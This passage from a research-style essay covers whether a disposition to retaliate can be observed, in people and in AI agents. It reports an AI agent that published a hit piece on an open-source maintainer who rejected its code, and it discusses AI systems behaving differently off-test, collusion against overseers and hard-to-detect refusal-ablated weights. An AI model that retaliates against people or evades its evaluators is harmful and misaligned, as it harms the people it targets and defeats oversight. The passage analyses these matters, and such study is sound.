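van Leeuwen, Noussair and colleagues (2014), in *Predictably Angry*, tested the first of these predictions with an ultimatum game. At Tilburg University, 131 proposers each chose between two ways of dividing €9 with a responder. They could keep €7 and offer €2, or keep €4 and offer €5. All 62 responders who received the generous offer accepted it. Of the 69 who received the mean one, 20 rejected it and left both players with nothing.

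Before the responders knew which game they would play, the experimenters photographed them with a neutral expression. They then filmed them reading aloud instructions for changing a printer cartridge and acting out a series of emotions, including anger. Later, 304 observers in Amsterdam saw pairs of responders who had received the mean offer. In each pair, one responder had rejected the offer and the other had accepted it. The observers had to say which was which, and earned €5 for each right answer in four randomly drawn trials. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

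| What observers saw | Observers | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral photo, 5 seconds | 74 | 54.8% |
| Neutral photo, 1 second | 54 | 54.9% |
| Silent film, reading printer instructions | 60 | 50.8% |
| Silent film, neutral and then acted anger | 52 | 52.4% |
| Silent film, seven acted emotions | 44 | 51.6% |

The results for photos are small but statistically solid (*p* = 0.002 for each), while none of the film results differs reliably from guessing. People who saw more of a responder therefore did worse, which van Leeuwen and colleagues attribute to irrelevant cues in the films. The abstract of the published version, *Predictably angry* (2018), mentions only the photos and describes the observers as 10% better than random guessing, which means about 55% correct.

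Observers did better with rejecters who seemed prone to anger, choosing correctly from photos about 62% of the time when the rejecter was among the seven with the highest anger scores. These scores are uncertain, because face-reading software measured anger at the moment of the offer in only 25 of the 69 responders. Among those 25, rejecters looked angrier than accepters, but the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.17).

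For the other 44, the experimenters estimated anger from facial asymmetry, the only one of eight traits that predicted anger in the 25. For most of the sample, then, the result shows only that observers could spot rejecters with asymmetric faces, not that they could spot angry ones.

Facial asymmetry was the most useful cue in the experiment. Always choosing the more asymmetric face would have picked the rejecter in 69% of pairs. The observers did far worse because they gave the cue too little weight. Responders in the more asymmetric half rejected the mean offer 18 percentage points more often than the others. A pilot sample gives this some support, with a gap of about 21 points, though it included only 28 people. Researchers have also linked asymmetry both to aggression under provocation and to more generous offers in ultimatum games.

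However, Frank had in mind signals that change with a person's feelings, and a lopsided face does not. It would be hard to fake, which helps against mimics, but it shows only that some people with a certain kind of face are slightly more likely to refuse a bad offer.

The Tilburg responders also had no reason to deceive anyone, since they posed before they had heard of the game. Only the film of acted anger bears on faking. When asked to look angry, people who later accepted the mean offer showed as much anger, according to the software, as those who rejected it. Observers who watched the acted anger could not reliably tell the two groups apart.

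### Angry faces as bargaining tools

In *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions* (2014), Reed, DeScioli and Pinker tested how an angry face affects the person looking at it. Proposers in an ultimatum game decided how much to offer while watching a film clip of a responder with an angry or a neutral expression, accompanied by a written threat. Some responders demanded an equal split, which is a believable threat because many people do refuse less. Others demanded 70% of the money, which is less believable because refusing a smaller but still decent share would mean giving up a lot of money.

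The angry expression raised offers when the demand was for 70% but made no difference when the demand was for half. We would expect this if an angry face adds credibility to a threat that needs it. It counts against the simpler idea that people give more to anyone who looks angry. Lawrence Reed told Medical Xpress, in *Angry faces back up verbal threats, making them seem more credible* (2014), that facial expressions are harder to control than words.

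But the responders in the clips were actors. As van Leeuwen and colleagues point out, they never made a real decision, so the experiment cannot show that an angry face predicts rejection or that proposers can tell a serious threat from an empty one. Proposers' accuracy cannot be compared with chance, because there were no real decisions to predict. If anything, the result supports Samuelson, since people with no intention of rejecting anything put on an angry face and proposers offered them more.

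*An Experiment on the Hypothesis of Involuntary Truth-Signalling in Bargaining* (Ockenfels and Selten, 1998) came closer to testing whether people involuntarily reveal the truth when they have a motive to hide it. Two people bargained face to face over a fixed sum. Each might have a private cost that would be subtracted from their share if they reached a deal. Onlookers watched and guessed who had one. If Frank and the philosopher David Gauthier are right, involuntary signs should make such guesses better than chance.

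Ockenfels and Selten found that onlookers guessed somewhat better than chance whether a bargainer had a cost to cover. The onlookers saw the bargaining as well as the faces, which weakens the support for leakage. A bargainer with a cost to cover has a good reason to hold out for more, and an onlooker could notice this without reading any involuntary signal. The hidden fact was also a cost rather than a temper, so the experiment tests the general theory but provides little evidence about revenge in particular.

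### What a proposer could do with a stranger's face

Slightly accurate judgments may still be useless. In the Tilburg game, 29% of responders rejected the mean offer. Suppose a proposer could see the responder's face and judge it correctly 54.8% of the time, as the observers did with photos. The chance of rejection would then be 33% for a responder who looked like a rejecter and 25% for one who didn't.

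The mean offer would earn the proposer about €4.68 on average in the first case and €5.24 in the second, while the generous offer always earns €4. A proposer who cared only about money would therefore make the mean offer to both, whatever the responder looked like. The proposer would have to judge correctly about 65% of the time before it paid to treat the two differently.

Even this result overstates how well a proposer can identify a rejecter, because the observers compared two people and knew that exactly one was a rejecter, whereas a proposer has to judge one face with nothing to compare it to. The trust game requires even greater accuracy. A truster with *v* = 2 needs partners to misjudge people like the truster less than about 22% of the time, but the Amsterdam observers, judging from photos, were wrong in 45% of their choices.

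People seem to recognise other traits about as well. Van Leeuwen and colleagues list more than a dozen experiments on whether observers can recognise cooperators, trustworthy partners or generous givers, and say accuracy is typically modest but better than chance. They doubt that spotting a cooperative person is the same skill as spotting an angry one. In one of these experiments, people judged trustworthiness less accurately from photographs that included hair and clothing than from photographs of the face alone.

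Rejecters who did not seem prone to anger were the hardest to read. There were only six of them, but when one appeared in a film, observers picked the right person only 45% of the time. A person who calmly refuses bad offers may give a stranger no warning.

Van Leeuwen and colleagues also describe an experiment by Jaschke and others in which proposers saw photographs of real responders before making their offers. The proposers offered more to responders who looked trustworthy, but looking trustworthy was unrelated to the lowest offer a responder would accept. Dominant-looking responders would accept lower offers, but the proposers did not offer them less.

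## Dispositions of AI systems and what an opponent can learn about them

An AI system has no face to read, but an opponent might inspect or test a language model's weights, which are the numbers set in training that determine its response to any input. An opponent might also examine the model's written instructions or its record of behaviour. Any of these could show whether the system will retaliate, provided that it has such a disposition at all.

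### What would count as retaliation

The definition of vengefulness applies to AI systems without any claim about feelings. A system has a retaliatory disposition if it has a stable tendency to harm a party that has wronged it, or wronged the person it acts for, when doing so lowers its material payoff and brings no later gain. Material payoff is harder to apply to AI because a person who takes revenge loses their own money or time, while an AI agent usually spends someone else's, such as the budget of the company that runs it. The loss can still determine whether anyone keeps using the agent, and so whether its type spreads.

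The experiment in *Outraged AI* (2025) comes close to testing revenge. A "dictator" divides 30 points with a receiver. The language model, which has 10 points of its own, sees the division and can reduce the dictator's earnings to zero, which loses the model between 0 and 9 points. The paper mainly claims that models gave more weight to emotion than to this loss. But the model punishes on behalf of the receiver, so the task measures enforcement of fairness. A test of revenge would make the model the receiver. Points also have no value to a model unless its training or prompt has given it a reason to keep them.

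Language models have shown little sign of revenge in other games. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents contributed tokens to a common pool and could then spend tokens to punish one another. If they were retaliating, the punishment an agent received in one round should have a clearly positive correlation with the punishment it dealt in the next, but the correlation was between −0.13 and +0.12. The agents punished high contributors more, and the option to punish slightly lowered their final contributions, whereas it raised those of human players by about 12 tokens. In a similar game in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), people punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave, while language models punished between 0 and 0.88 times.

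### The type is the whole system

These results come from particular models and prompts, and changing either can change the outcome. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Willis and colleagues, who gave agents aggressive, cooperative or neutral dispositions and had them play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Aggressive agents did better when they ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o than on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, while the two models gave similar results for the other dispositions.

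A "type" in the evolutionary models therefore corresponds to the whole acting system, which includes the weights, the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before any conversation), the tools, any stored memory and whatever the operator adds along the way. Tools matter because they help set *c*, the cost of inflicting a unit of harm, and in the trust game a taste for revenge deters only if it exceeds *c*. The same weights and prompt might deter nobody if the system can only send messages, but deter strongly if it can also cancel orders or publish reviews.

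A case from February 2026 shows how much of an AI agent's disposition an opponent can miss. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the charting software Matplotlib, rejected code from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun, and the agent published an article attacking him. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the anonymous operator had rotated the agent between models from several companies so that no single company could see all of its activity. A file called SOUL.md described the agent's personality in ordinary English. It included instructions to hold strong opinions and "Don't stand down", and it said the agent could change the file itself. The operator claims that he neither asked for the article nor read it before publication, and Shambaugh believes him.

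The attack followed a perceived wrong, but nothing shows that it was vengeful in the strict sense. The agent may have lost nothing by publishing, and it might have been pressing Shambaugh to accept the code. The case is clearer about observability. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on Shambaugh's blog, The Shamblog, shows the agent's personality file alongside the default version, but the operator released the file only after the attack. When Shambaugh rejected the code, he had no way to read the agent's instructions, and knowing which model was running that day would not have revealed them.

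### Where the evolutionary models fit

In the evolutionary models, a single process selects among types, always by material payoff. AI systems go through several kinds of selection, and each can use a different criterion. Training strengthens behaviour that earns reward, developers decide which trained version to release, and buyers and operators decide which systems and prompts to keep. Suppose a company uses an agent as the truster in the trust game, and the agent loses 2 by retaliating against a supplier who cheated. If the company compares agents by their total earnings over many deals, selection works roughly as in the models. If it rates them on single conversations, it counts the loss from each reprisal but not the betrayals that fear of the agent prevented.

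Training can also fail to account for deterrence. In Heifetz and colleagues' analysis, a small bias benefits its owner only through the opponent's reaction. If the other side never learns anything about the agent during training, that reaction is missing, so training does not reward a taste for revenge for its deterrent effect, even if everyone will be able to see the finished system's disposition. A reward that simply penalised hostile behaviour would remove the taste whether or not it deterred anyone.

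A large developer also faces much lower obstacles than a lone mutant to spreading visible revenge among strangers. Friedman and Singh's threshold problem arises because a meek population would first have to become slightly vengeful, which deters nobody and brings a small loss. A developer can skip this stage by building an agent with *v* = 2. The developer can also release many copies at once, until vengeful agents make up more than about 3.6% of trusters. Above that share, partners who misjudge one truster in ten do better to cooperate with anyone who looks vengeful.

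Concentrated ownership can sustain vengeful dispositions even when nobody can observe them. In the hidden version of the trust game, deterrence fails because each individual truster does better by being meek. But suppose that one company runs 30% of all trusters and that only its agents are vengeful. Partners then cooperate, because the vengeful share is above the 25% threshold. If the company made all its agents meek, partners would start to defect and its average payoff would fall from 0.760 to −0.045. The company therefore does better to keep them vengeful, although the other 70% of trusters benefit from the deterrence without being vengeful themselves. Partners need to know roughly how common vengeful agents are, but they don't need to recognise any of them.

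Matching is rarely random. A platform may pair copies of one AI model with each other, and a buyer who expects trouble can choose another product. Theoretical models that assume random pairing are therefore at best a rough guide to who gains.

The assumption that dispositions change more slowly than behaviour fails more seriously. An operator can rewrite a system prompt between two meetings, before any partner can learn what the old prompt contained. A partner who knew an agent's disposition exactly yesterday may be wrong about it today, even though the agent still has the same name.

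The models also assume that agents choose whatever best satisfies their preferences, but a developer can instead install a fixed rule. DiGiovanni and colleagues study what happens when such rules compete with preferences. In a game where a player who chooses *x* against an opponent's *y* earns (12 − *y* − *x*)*x*, two selfish players each choose 4 and earn 16. Against a program known to always choose 6, a selfish opponent does best by choosing 3, so the program earns 18 and the opponent earns 9. If two such programs play each other, both earn nothing.

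In DiGiovanni and colleagues' model, agents with altruistic or spiteful preferences are no longer the only stable type once agents can also follow fixed rules. If the model penalizes complex reasoning, a simple fixed action wins in any single game. Preferences become stable again when agents play many different games and are penalized for every rule that applies to only one of them. By this reasoning, revenge in an agent built for one task is more likely to take the form of a rule, such as rejecting every offer below half, while a general-purpose agent is more likely to have a broad vengeful disposition.

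### Instructions as commitments

Developers and operators choose AI systems' dispositions deliberately, so the theory of delegation is at least as relevant as evolution. In that theory, a principal has something at stake and an agent plays on the principal's behalf. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* credits Thomas Schelling with the idea that an agent with irreversible instructions is a commitment device. For example, a principal who would accept a bad offer can commit to rejecting it by sending an agent with irreversible instructions to refuse.

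Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, found that if everyone knows the contracts between principals and agents, delegation can make any Pareto optimal outcome (one where no player can do better without another doing worse) the only subgame-perfect outcome. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, found that contracts that outsiders cannot see do not commit anyone, as far as Nash equilibrium outcomes go. This holds if everyone knows that some contract would solve the ordinary problems between principal and agent, and that the two have the same preferences over income and effort.

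*Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) illustrates the argument with an ultimatum game. A proposer chooses between a low offer, which gives the proposer $5 and the responder $1, and a high offer, which reverses the amounts. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder playing in person accepts $1, so the proposer makes the low offer.

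The responder can instead hire an agent. A "tough" contract pays the agent only for rejecting a low offer or accepting a high one, while a "weak" contract pays for accepting either. If the proposer can read the contract, the responder chooses the tough one and receives the high offer. If hiring the agent costs $1 in total, the responder ends up with $4 instead of $1. The agent doesn't need to be angry to carry out the threat, because the contract pays it to reject a low offer.

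Now suppose the proposer sees the agent but not the contract. A high offer earns the proposer $1 from either kind of agent, while a low offer earns $5 from a weak agent and nothing from a tough one. The high offer is therefore better if the chance of a tough agent exceeds 80%. Either of two outcomes is possible, depending on what the proposer expects. In one, the proposer would suspect any agent of being weak, so the responder does not hire one. In the other, the proposer expects a tough agent and makes the high offer.

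Koçkesen and Ok consider the second result more reasonable. A responder with a weak agent gets the same $1 as without one and also has to pay the agent. A proposer who unexpectedly meets an agent should therefore infer that its instructions are tough. Koçkesen and Ok extend this argument to a large class of games in which players move in turn, as long as hiring is cheap enough and the principal cannot renegotiate the contract once play begins. They also note that Katz's theorem covers only Nash outcomes, which can depend on threats that nobody would carry out.

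Other work also finds that secrecy doesn't always destroy commitment. In *Strategic Delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) write that the intuition that hidden contracts cannot commit anyone is convincing but harder to establish formally. They cite Fershtman and Kalai (1997), who describe in *Unobserved Delegation* cases in which hidden delegation still helps. Whether it does depends on whether the agent is given incentives or instructions, on repetition, and on the probability that outsiders observe the contract. Katz himself found that terms written to solve ordinary problems between principal and agent can commit the agent as a side effect. For example, a shop that forbids its sales agent to give discounts, in order to prevent fraud, also makes the agent a tougher bargainer.

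When someone hires an agent, an opponent can infer that the agent has tough instructions, because only those would justify the expense. This inference is weaker for AI agents because people use them to save time, so an opponent learns little about an AI agent's instructions from its presence.

An agent's threat to reject low offers is less credible if its owner can secretly change its instructions. Suppose the proposer has read a system prompt that tells the agent to reject low offers, but knows that the owner can edit it at any moment. If the proposer offers $1 anyway, the owner gains by telling the agent to accept, since rejecting the offer would leave the owner with nothing. The proposer can foresee this, so the prompt deters low offers no more than the owner's own word would. To make the threat credible, the owner has to show the proposer the instructions and also show that nobody will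 change them before the agent acts.

### Programs that read each other

At the opposite extreme from a secret contract, each side could read all of the other's instructions. Moshe Tennenholtz formalised this case in 2004 as program equilibrium. Each player submits a program, which reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. A pair of programs is in equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

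In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) use a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives 0. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. Tennenholtz's example program, which they call CliqueBot, cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. Two copies cooperate and earn 2 each. A player who secretly preferred to defect would have to submit different code, so CliqueBot would defect and the player would earn at most 0.

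CliqueBot defects against any program that differs from it by even a single character. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is more flexible. It cooperates only if it finds a formal proof, up to a certain length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. If the length limit is large enough, it cooperates with a copy of itself. No opponent can exploit it, because the proof system proves only true statements.

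### What an opponent cannot check

Duclaux and colleagues then weaken the assumption that programs can read everything about each other. Someone may be able to question a deployed AI model without seeing its weights, or may know only which company made it. In their formal model, each program receives a belief about its opponent, which assigns a probability to each program the opponent might be. A *transparency map* specifies the belief that each program produces in its opponent. Under full transparency, that belief assigns probability 1 to the true program, and under no transparency, every program produces the same belief.

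A player has undetectable deviations if, for any program they submit, any belief it receives and any action they might prefer, they could submit another program that looks the same to the opponent but takes that action. If both players have undetectable deviations, the equilibria of the program game in which nobody randomises have exactly the same outcomes as the Nash equilibria of the original game in which nobody randomises.

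To prove this, suppose that two programs cooperate in equilibrium, and that one player swaps theirs for a look-alike that defects. The opponent's program receives the same belief as before, so it still cooperates, and the player who swapped earns 3 instead of 2. The original pair was therefore not in equilibrium. Players can make the same swap in any game, so in equilibrium each player's action must already be a best reply to the other's. Conversely, players can reach any such equilibrium of the original game by submitting programs that take a fixed action regardless of what they learn.

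Duclaux and colleagues prove the first half separately for each player, so it also applies when only one player in the prisoner's dilemma has undetectable deviations. That player must defect in equilibrium. The other would get −1 by cooperating, and so does better with a program that always defects. An AI system with fully public code therefore gains no cooperation from its openness if its counterpart can deviate unseen.

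The theorem does not directly rule out deterrence by revenge, for the reason that Koçkesen and Ok gave about Katz. In the trust game, trust backed by an unused threat is a Nash equilibrium. A truster who secretly replaces a vengeful agent with a meek look-alike gains nothing unless a partner defects. As with hidden avengers, the truster has a reason to switch only if partners sometimes defect by mistake.

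Testing a system can also miss deviations. If the opponent sees only how a program responds to certain test inputs, the program can do anything on other inputs undetected. Duclaux and colleagues connect this problem with evaluation awareness in AI systems.

### Cooperation as transparency rises

To study cases between the extremes, Duclaux and colleagues ran eight programs against each other in the prisoner's dilemma. One program always cooperates and one always defects. TitForTatBot copies what its opponent would do to the program that always cooperates. DupocBot and its mirror image search for proofs. The mirror image cooperates unless it can prove that the opponent will defect. The other three simulate the opponent against various test partners.

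The simulations under full transparency started with 1,000 populations, each a random mixture of the eight programs, and programs that earned more became more common. Every population ended in full cooperation. DupocBot always survived, usually alongside TitForTatBot and the program that always cooperates.

When transparency is partial, a program cooperates if its belief about its opponent assigns enough probability to programs it would cooperate with. The probability it requires is called its caution. Suppose DupocBot meets a copy of itself and receives a belief that assigns 67% to DupocBot, 9% each to TitForTatBot and two other programs, and the rest to the remaining four. It would cooperate with DupocBot, TitForTatBot and the program that always cooperates, which together have about 77%. It therefore cooperates if its caution is 0.7 and defects if its caution is 0.8, even though its opponent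 is identical to it.

Duclaux and colleagues measure transparency from 0 to 1, as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes. They use two kinds of imperfect signal. Behavioural signals make programs that act alike hard to tell apart, and syntactic signals do the same for programs with similar code. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation became an equilibrium.

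| Caution | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at each threshold is abrupt. With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation is possible, and selection leads every simulated population to it. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency, so transparency makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

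Below the threshold, populations nearly always ended in mutual defection. The exceptions were in three narrow ranges of behavioural transparency (0.03 at a caution of 0.7, 0.13 to 0.15 at 0.8, and 0.34 to 0.37 at 0.9). Partly cooperative equilibria exist there, but populations cycle among four of the programs without ever settling, and both players cooperate about 20% of the time on average.

The clean thresholds also depend on an unsolved question about the length of proofs, whose answer determines how DupocBot fares against two of the other programs. Duclaux and colleagues assume one answer for their main results. They do not claim a single threshold under the other answer, because cooperative equilibria then also appear in separate ranges of low transparency, though high transparency still brings full cooperation.

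The programs also use their information crudely. At any transparency above zero, each of the eight produces a different belief, so a program that knew which belief each one produces could identify its opponent exactly. These programs only add up probabilities and compare the total with their caution. The thresholds therefore depend partly on that rule, and a program that made better use of its information might cooperate at much lower transparency.

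Duclaux and colleagues call their programs toys and say that much work remains before the theory can apply to large neural networks. They are interested in collusion, where cooperation between AI systems works against the people overseeing them, but they measure only cooperation. None of the programs takes revenge, because defecting against a suspected defector loses the program nothing, and the game has no other move that would let it harm an opponent at a loss to itself.

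In the trust game, the partner's payoffs would also determine the level of caution, which Duclaux and colleagues vary freely. The level would be 0.25 towards trusters whose vengeful type has *v* = 2, and about 0.83 if *v* = 0.6.

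## Published weights, source code and stated rules of behaviour

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. If a company's agent uses one, a partner can betray a private copy and see how it responds before deciding how to treat the agent itself.

### Provoking a private copy

Suppose the truster in the trust game is an agent of this kind. The partner runs a copy of it in an imaginary deal, waits for the copy to trust, defects, and records whether the copy inflicts 4 units of harm. Language models normally generate text partly at random, so the copy may retaliate in one run and not in the next. The partner repeats the scene 1,000 times to estimate how often it retaliates. If the copy retaliates 400 times, the true rate is probably between 37% and 43%. Defecting on the real agent would then earn the partner about 2 − 4 × 0.4 = 0.4, and cooperating earns 1, so the partner cooperates.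 If the rate were below 25%, the partner would earn more by defecting.

Anyone with a model's published weights can run a private copy and simulate a betrayal to see how the model reacts, whereas a person's partner finds out only after betraying them, when it is too late. Private copies also remove much of the Viceroy problem, in which a model threatens revenge but never takes it, because the simulation will show that it doesn't retaliate.

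The same method helps a partner who wants to cheat. Suppose the copy retaliates 90% of the time when the partner openly refuses to pay, but only 10% of the time when the partner blames a bank error. The partner keeps 2 either way. Defecting with the excuse is worth 2 − 0.4 = 1.6, so the partner defects and blames the bank. With open weights, deterrence therefore depends on the mildest reaction a partner can find. A person may also retaliate less after some excuses, but an opponent rarely gets the chance to search for them.

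Such a search can mislead a careless partner. If the true rate of retaliation is 30% for every excuse and the partner tries 100 excuses ten times each, about three will bring no retaliation by chance. Defecting with one of those would be worth only 0.8 on average, less than cooperating. Rerunning the promising excuses would expose the error with little computation. Rare but severe reprisals are harder to rule out. If the copy never retaliates in 3,000 runs, the true rate is probably below 0.1%, but a reprisal of more than 1,000 units could deter the partner even at that rate.

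### What the copy leaves out

A copy of an agent may behave differently from the original even if their weights are identical, because the operator adds a system prompt, tools and settings that the agent's partner may not see, as in the case of MJ Rathbun.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CertClaim*, measured how much such additions matter for coding agents. They ran Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, in nine configurations that an honest provider might use, which differed in such things as the system prompt and whether the model reasoned before answering. They also made or obtained altered versions of the weights. The behaviour of three of the honest configurations differed more from the default (median standardised distances of 4.6 to 13.5) than that of three of the altered models (1.7 to 3.1). A partner can therefore test exactly the right weights and still get a poor estimate of how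 an agent will behave. These figures describe how agents write and test code, so they do not measure how far a prompt can shift a rate of retaliation.

Later fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, is another source of error. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3 8B on computer code and could then detect a change in how it continued Wikipedia articles, often after a single pass through the training data. A company that fine-tunes its agent on invoices might therefore unintentionally change how the agent reacts to betrayal.

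The partner also simulates only the situations they think of, so the undetectable deviations described earlier are still possible. An agent might tolerate one unpaid invoice but retaliate after the third, or retaliate only when it has a tool that the simulation lacked.

The partner can allow for these doubts by discounting the measured rate. Suppose the copy retaliates with probability *r* and the real agent matches the copy with probability *z*, and that an agent that doesn't match never retaliates. Deterrence then requires *rz* to exceed 25%. If the copy always retaliates, the partner is deterred when it is more than 25% sure of the match, but if the copy retaliates 40% of the time, the partner has to be more than 62.5% sure.

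### Changing a tendency inside the model

Having the weights also allows people to work on the model's internals. One of Lu and colleagues' altered models is a "refusal-ablated" version of Qwen3.5-27B, which has had its tendency to refuse requests removed. Removing a tendency this way requires finding, at least roughly, what produces it inside the model. But success at removing refusals doesn't show that anyone could work out a model's rate of retaliation from its weights. Researchers can trigger refusals at will, while a disposition to take revenge may appear only after a particular kind of betrayal.

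The editing itself threatens deterrence. If an operator could remove retaliation as neatly as refusal, the edited model would be close to a perfect mimic, because it would seem like the published model but suffer none of the losses that come from taking revenge. Lu and colleagues found that such edits can be hard to detect from outside. When they adapted Gao and colleagues' test to allow for all nine honest configurations, it did worse than chance at telling the refusal-ablated model from the original.

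### Checking which model is running

A partner who has studied a published model still needs to know whether the agent runs on it. Users often face the same uncertainty, since most reach a model through an interface that another company runs. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited three unofficial services that claimed to offer leading companies' models, and 45.83% of its model identity tests failed. If a partner took this as the chance that an agent was running on a substitute that never retaliated, the published model would need to retaliate more than 46% of the time to deter that partner. Official services may be much more reliable, but an operator who buys access from a reseller may not know which model its own agent uses.

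Gao and colleagues' test compares an interface's outputs with those of reference weights. The auditor sends the same prompts to both and counts the positions at which pairs of answers contain the same word or character. If *A* is the average agreement between two answers, the test statistic is

*A*(reference, reference) + *A*(service, service) − 2*A*(reference, service).

Suppose a prompt describes someone cheating the model, and the auditor records only whether the first word of each answer is "accept" or "reject". If the reference model rejects 80% of the time and the service 50%, two reference answers agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two answers from the service agree with probability 0.5, and so do one answer from each. The statistic is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18, and it would be zero if the two rejected at the same rate. To test whether chance could produce a gap that large,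 the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate the statistic each time.

With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4%, which is its chance of detecting a typical alteration, such as watermarking or storing the weights at lower precision. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 interfaces that nine companies offered for Llama models in the summer of 2024, and the outputs of 11 differed from those of the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than $1. A failed test shows that the outputs differ but not why, and the service may still be running the right model with different settings.

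Lu and colleagues show that this ambiguity leads to false accusations. When an honest service switched off Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning mode, Gao and colleagues' test and two others rejected the service every time. A larger sample makes such false accusations more likely, because the test detects the real but innocent difference more reliably. Lu and colleagues' method starts with a list of the configurations a provider may use. It rejects the provider's claim only if no single configuration on the list accounts for all the evidence, which includes the agent's working habits, its usage and its answers to separate test questions.

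The method was tested on eight models in 18 settings. It kept the rate of false accusations at the intended 5% in every setting, to within sampling error. Its average AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen substitute looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest service, was 0.992. The AUC fell to 0.877 for models made by blending the claimed weights with those of a closely related model.

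Even a perfect version of this audit would give a partner in the trust game only part of what they need. It accepts listed changes to the system prompt as legitimate, although such a change might turn a vengeful agent into a meek one. The auditor must also control the software through which the agent works and every request the agent receives. A user or a marketplace can do that, but a partner who only exchanges messages with another company's agent cannot.

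### Proof from the provider

Partners could learn more if providers cooperated. *DiFR* (2025) relies on the provider and the checker sharing the random seed used to choose among possible words. A checker who runs the reference weights with the same seed should get nearly the same text, so a substitute model whose answers are only similar on average would stand out. But many techniques require access that hosted services do not give, as *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out.

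Remote attestation uses hardware to show which program a computer is running. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a procedure in which a program runs in an isolated part of a computer and the hardware takes a measurement that identifies it. The hardware then signs a document containing this measurement and a fingerprint of the program's input and output. The operator cannot forge the signature, so a partner who has the public program can check that it produced the output.

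The value of the proof depends on what the hardware measures. The Proof-of-Guardrail system measures a public safety program, and the developer's own agent loads afterwards, so a partner learns that the safety program ran but not which agent was running. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) presents Omega, a system whose reports cover the language models, any small add-on weights from fine-tuning, the agent's code and its policy, and so would expose a swapped model. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) notes that an agent can present a valid identity credential while running a compromised model, so a credential alone would not expose the swap.

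Another design, *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), checks the model and a fingerprint of the system prompt against approved versions before the agent runs. That would address the hidden prompt directly, but so far the design exists only as a simulation in code. In the simulation, the same process runs the agent and performs the checks, and outsiders receive no signed report. If a request later reaches agents in other organisations, the design does not re-check them.

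The narrow scope of Proof-of-Guardrail could help with deterrence. An operator could keep its model secret and still put a retaliation rule in the public program, such as one that cancels a partner's orders after a missed payment. The partner could then read and verify the threat without learning anything else about the agent.

Attestation shows which program is running, but the owner can still switch the agent off before it retaliates, just as an owner can edit a system prompt. A partner will therefore ignore even a verified threat unless the program can act before the owner intervenes or the owner has given up control of it.

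### Programs that their opponents read

A short program is much easier to read than a model's weights. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) studied whether language models can understand such programs and what code the models write when they know an opponent will read it.

In the first test, models had to predict whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini answered correctly 88.0% of the time when the programs had uninformative names, and 84.2% of the time when scrambled text replaced nearly every name in the code. Models were less accurate with programs that acted partly at random. An error rate of 12% would be low enough for a truster with *v* = 2 in the noisy trust game, where partners have to misjudge such trusters less than about 22%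 of the time. But the test does not measure whether a model can spot a retaliator, because a program that always cooperates and one that punishes every defection both cooperate with a constant cooperator, so they have the same right answer.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the open-weight model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. One game was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with 3 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a lone defector whose opponent gets 0. The other was the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and earn 1 point for each coin they take, but taking a coin of the opponent's colour deducts 2 points from the opponent. Each match lasted ten stages. Before writing a new program, an agent could read the opponent's previous one, and during play each program received the opponent's current code.

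Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner instructed some agents to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively, and others to deceive where it helped. Every type did best against cooperative agents. The plain score-maximisers and the deceptive agents exploited them only moderately, and the deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents. When the researchers let the more successful types spread, plain score-maximisers took over in the Coin Game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperative population and a deceptive one were both stable.

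These results do not show whether reading code changed cooperation or exploitation, because there was no comparison group of agents that could not read each other's code. Reading code seems to have mattered less as play went on, since the programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards, when they relied more on the history of play. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on simple variants of tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move and does not require reading code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also cite an earlier experiment in which mutually transparent agents, trained by reinforcement learning, did not reach cooperative equilibria.

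In a separate trial, pairs of programs that DeepSeek-V3 wrote cooperated in 85.5% of moves. But the model had been told to write programs that cooperate with similar opponents, so the trial mainly shows that it could carry out a cooperative design.

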